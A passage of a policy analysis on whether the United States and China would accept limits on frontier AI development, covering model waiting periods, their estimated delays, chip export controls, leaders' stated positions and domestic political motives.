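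Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next ones. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading companies wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to calculate how much these waits would delay superintelligence. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

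| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | 1 to 2% | Under 1% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | 20% | 10% |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | 69% | 35% |

The last two rows assume that every leading American company waits and China does not slow down. If only Anthropic waits, its American competitors will keep most of the country's lead over China. China would probably slow down too, so the percentages overstate what the United States would lose. Even so, a 60-day wait could use up more than half of a short lead, and it would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

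Anthropic was therefore risking its position against OpenAI and Google much more than the American position against China. It used the delay mainly to protect its model's parameters from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend. Better protection would make it harder for China to catch up. A government determined to preserve its lead could support much of this slowdown without caring about safety.

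According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that the United States has other ways of holding China back, that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that it must balance fear of China against safety. To hold China back, he backs three bills on chips and related exports. In terms of the earlier models, tighter controls lengthen the lead, and the companies then use some of the extra time for safety. This could satisfy a leader with a high k, but a follower would see both the controls and the use of the lead for safety as containment.

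Lifland thinks reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would need China's co-operation. The AI Futures Project favours pausing AI research now, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard for an international deal. If China refused and raced on, the Project would have the United States resume as slowly as it could "without losing to China", so even the fallback depends on relative position.

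### How much of a lead each side wants

Trump set a looser condition for restraint than Sullivan or Amodei. Reuters, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), reported that Trump did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. His condition would permit guardrails that erase the American lead. The next table applies each position literally to possible treaty terms.

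| Position | Freeze with the United States ahead | Equal ceilings | Limits that leave China ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, 2022: the largest possible lead | Only if the lead would not otherwise grow | No | No |
| Amodei, 2026: no sacrifice of the American lead | Yes | No | No |
| Trump, November 2026: not far behind China | Yes | Yes | Only if China's lead is small |
| China, as Salib sees it: not permanently second | Only if temporary | Yes | Yes |

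On this reading, Trump's condition and Salib's account of China leave room for equal ceilings. But Berkowitz reported that Trump has also said the main thing in the AI race is beating China, and if he meant that, he would reject equal ceilings. Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Trump can state a seemingly generous condition without having to act on it while nobody is offering an agreement that would test it.

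Chinese statements leave as much unclear. Officials speak of co-operation and human control, but neither term commits China to staying behind the United States or to stopping once it has caught up. In Beijing Review, the sociologist Edemilson Paraná argues that belief in a race can create one. If each side assumes that restraint will only let the other move ahead, both will speed up, and American restrictions will push China towards self-reliance, which Washington will treat as a reason for more restrictions. He does not think dialogue will end the competition. Beijing Review is a state magazine, and the argument suits China because it treats American controls as a cause of the race, but the same reasoning applies to China's own draft controls.

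### What the public and AI workers have been asked

Voters could limit what either American party accepts, but a poll can show how only if it includes questions about China's position. The poll that Roussel and colleagues cite measures Americans' fear of AI but not what they would give up to reduce the danger.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Its stated reason is that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that slowing down would work only if countries did it together. Because the signatories chose to sign, their number does not show what share of the industry agrees. They asked for the ability to slow down, not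 for a slowdown at any particular time.

Neither the poll nor the statement addresses whether people would accept limits that left China ahead. Asking whether the United States should accept limits only if China does would not settle this either, because people might insist on China's participation out of fear of cheating, fear of falling behind, or a sense of fairness.

An experiment could separate these motives by telling all participants that inspectors would certainly catch any cheating and varying only where the limits left each country. One group would read that the limits kept the United States six months ahead, another that they left the countries level, and a third that they left China six months ahead. The trade experiments suggest that support would fall when China gained more, but those results may not carry over to AI.

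### Lobbying, mistrust and domestic politics

Other motives could explain much of this conduct. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, and *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes Amodei and Huang as on opposite sides over China all year. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to deprive of chips, so its warnings also serve its business. But it has given up revenue by refusing Chinese-owned customers, which a profit motive alone would not explain.

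Lobbying explains the 2025 chip sales better than it explains the restrictions. When the United States introduced the controls in 2022, its largest AI chipmaker stood to lose from them, and Anthropic was a small company that had not yet released a product. Washington restricted sales against the wishes of the industry with the most at stake, so concern about China's gain is a more plausible explanation for the restrictions.

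Distrust of verification explains the talks well but the chip controls less well. In the talks, both governments have accepted only promises that need no inspection, as would two governments that expected cheating but did not mind each other's gains. With the chip controls, the United States did not ask China for a promise and then doubt that China would keep it. Some officials do fear a form of cheating, in which chips sold for civilian use end up with the armed forces. But the November rule targets the training of advanced models in general, so even perfect inspection of how Chinese companies used the chips would not remove the American objection.

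Domestic politics probably explains the timing of the November rule. The scandal at Nvidia made the existing loophole embarrassing, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Politics explains the rule's contents less well. The government could have responded to the scandal by investigating Nvidia alone, but it limited the computing power available to Chinese companies in more than one part of the world, as both parties had done before.

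The new Congress might pass both the chip bills that Amodei supports and domestic limits on AI. A treaty would be harder because it would need Republican votes to reach two thirds of the Senate. An American president could therefore find it easier to slow American companies and restrict Chinese ones than to sign an agreement that treated both alike, even if the president thought equal limits would be safer.
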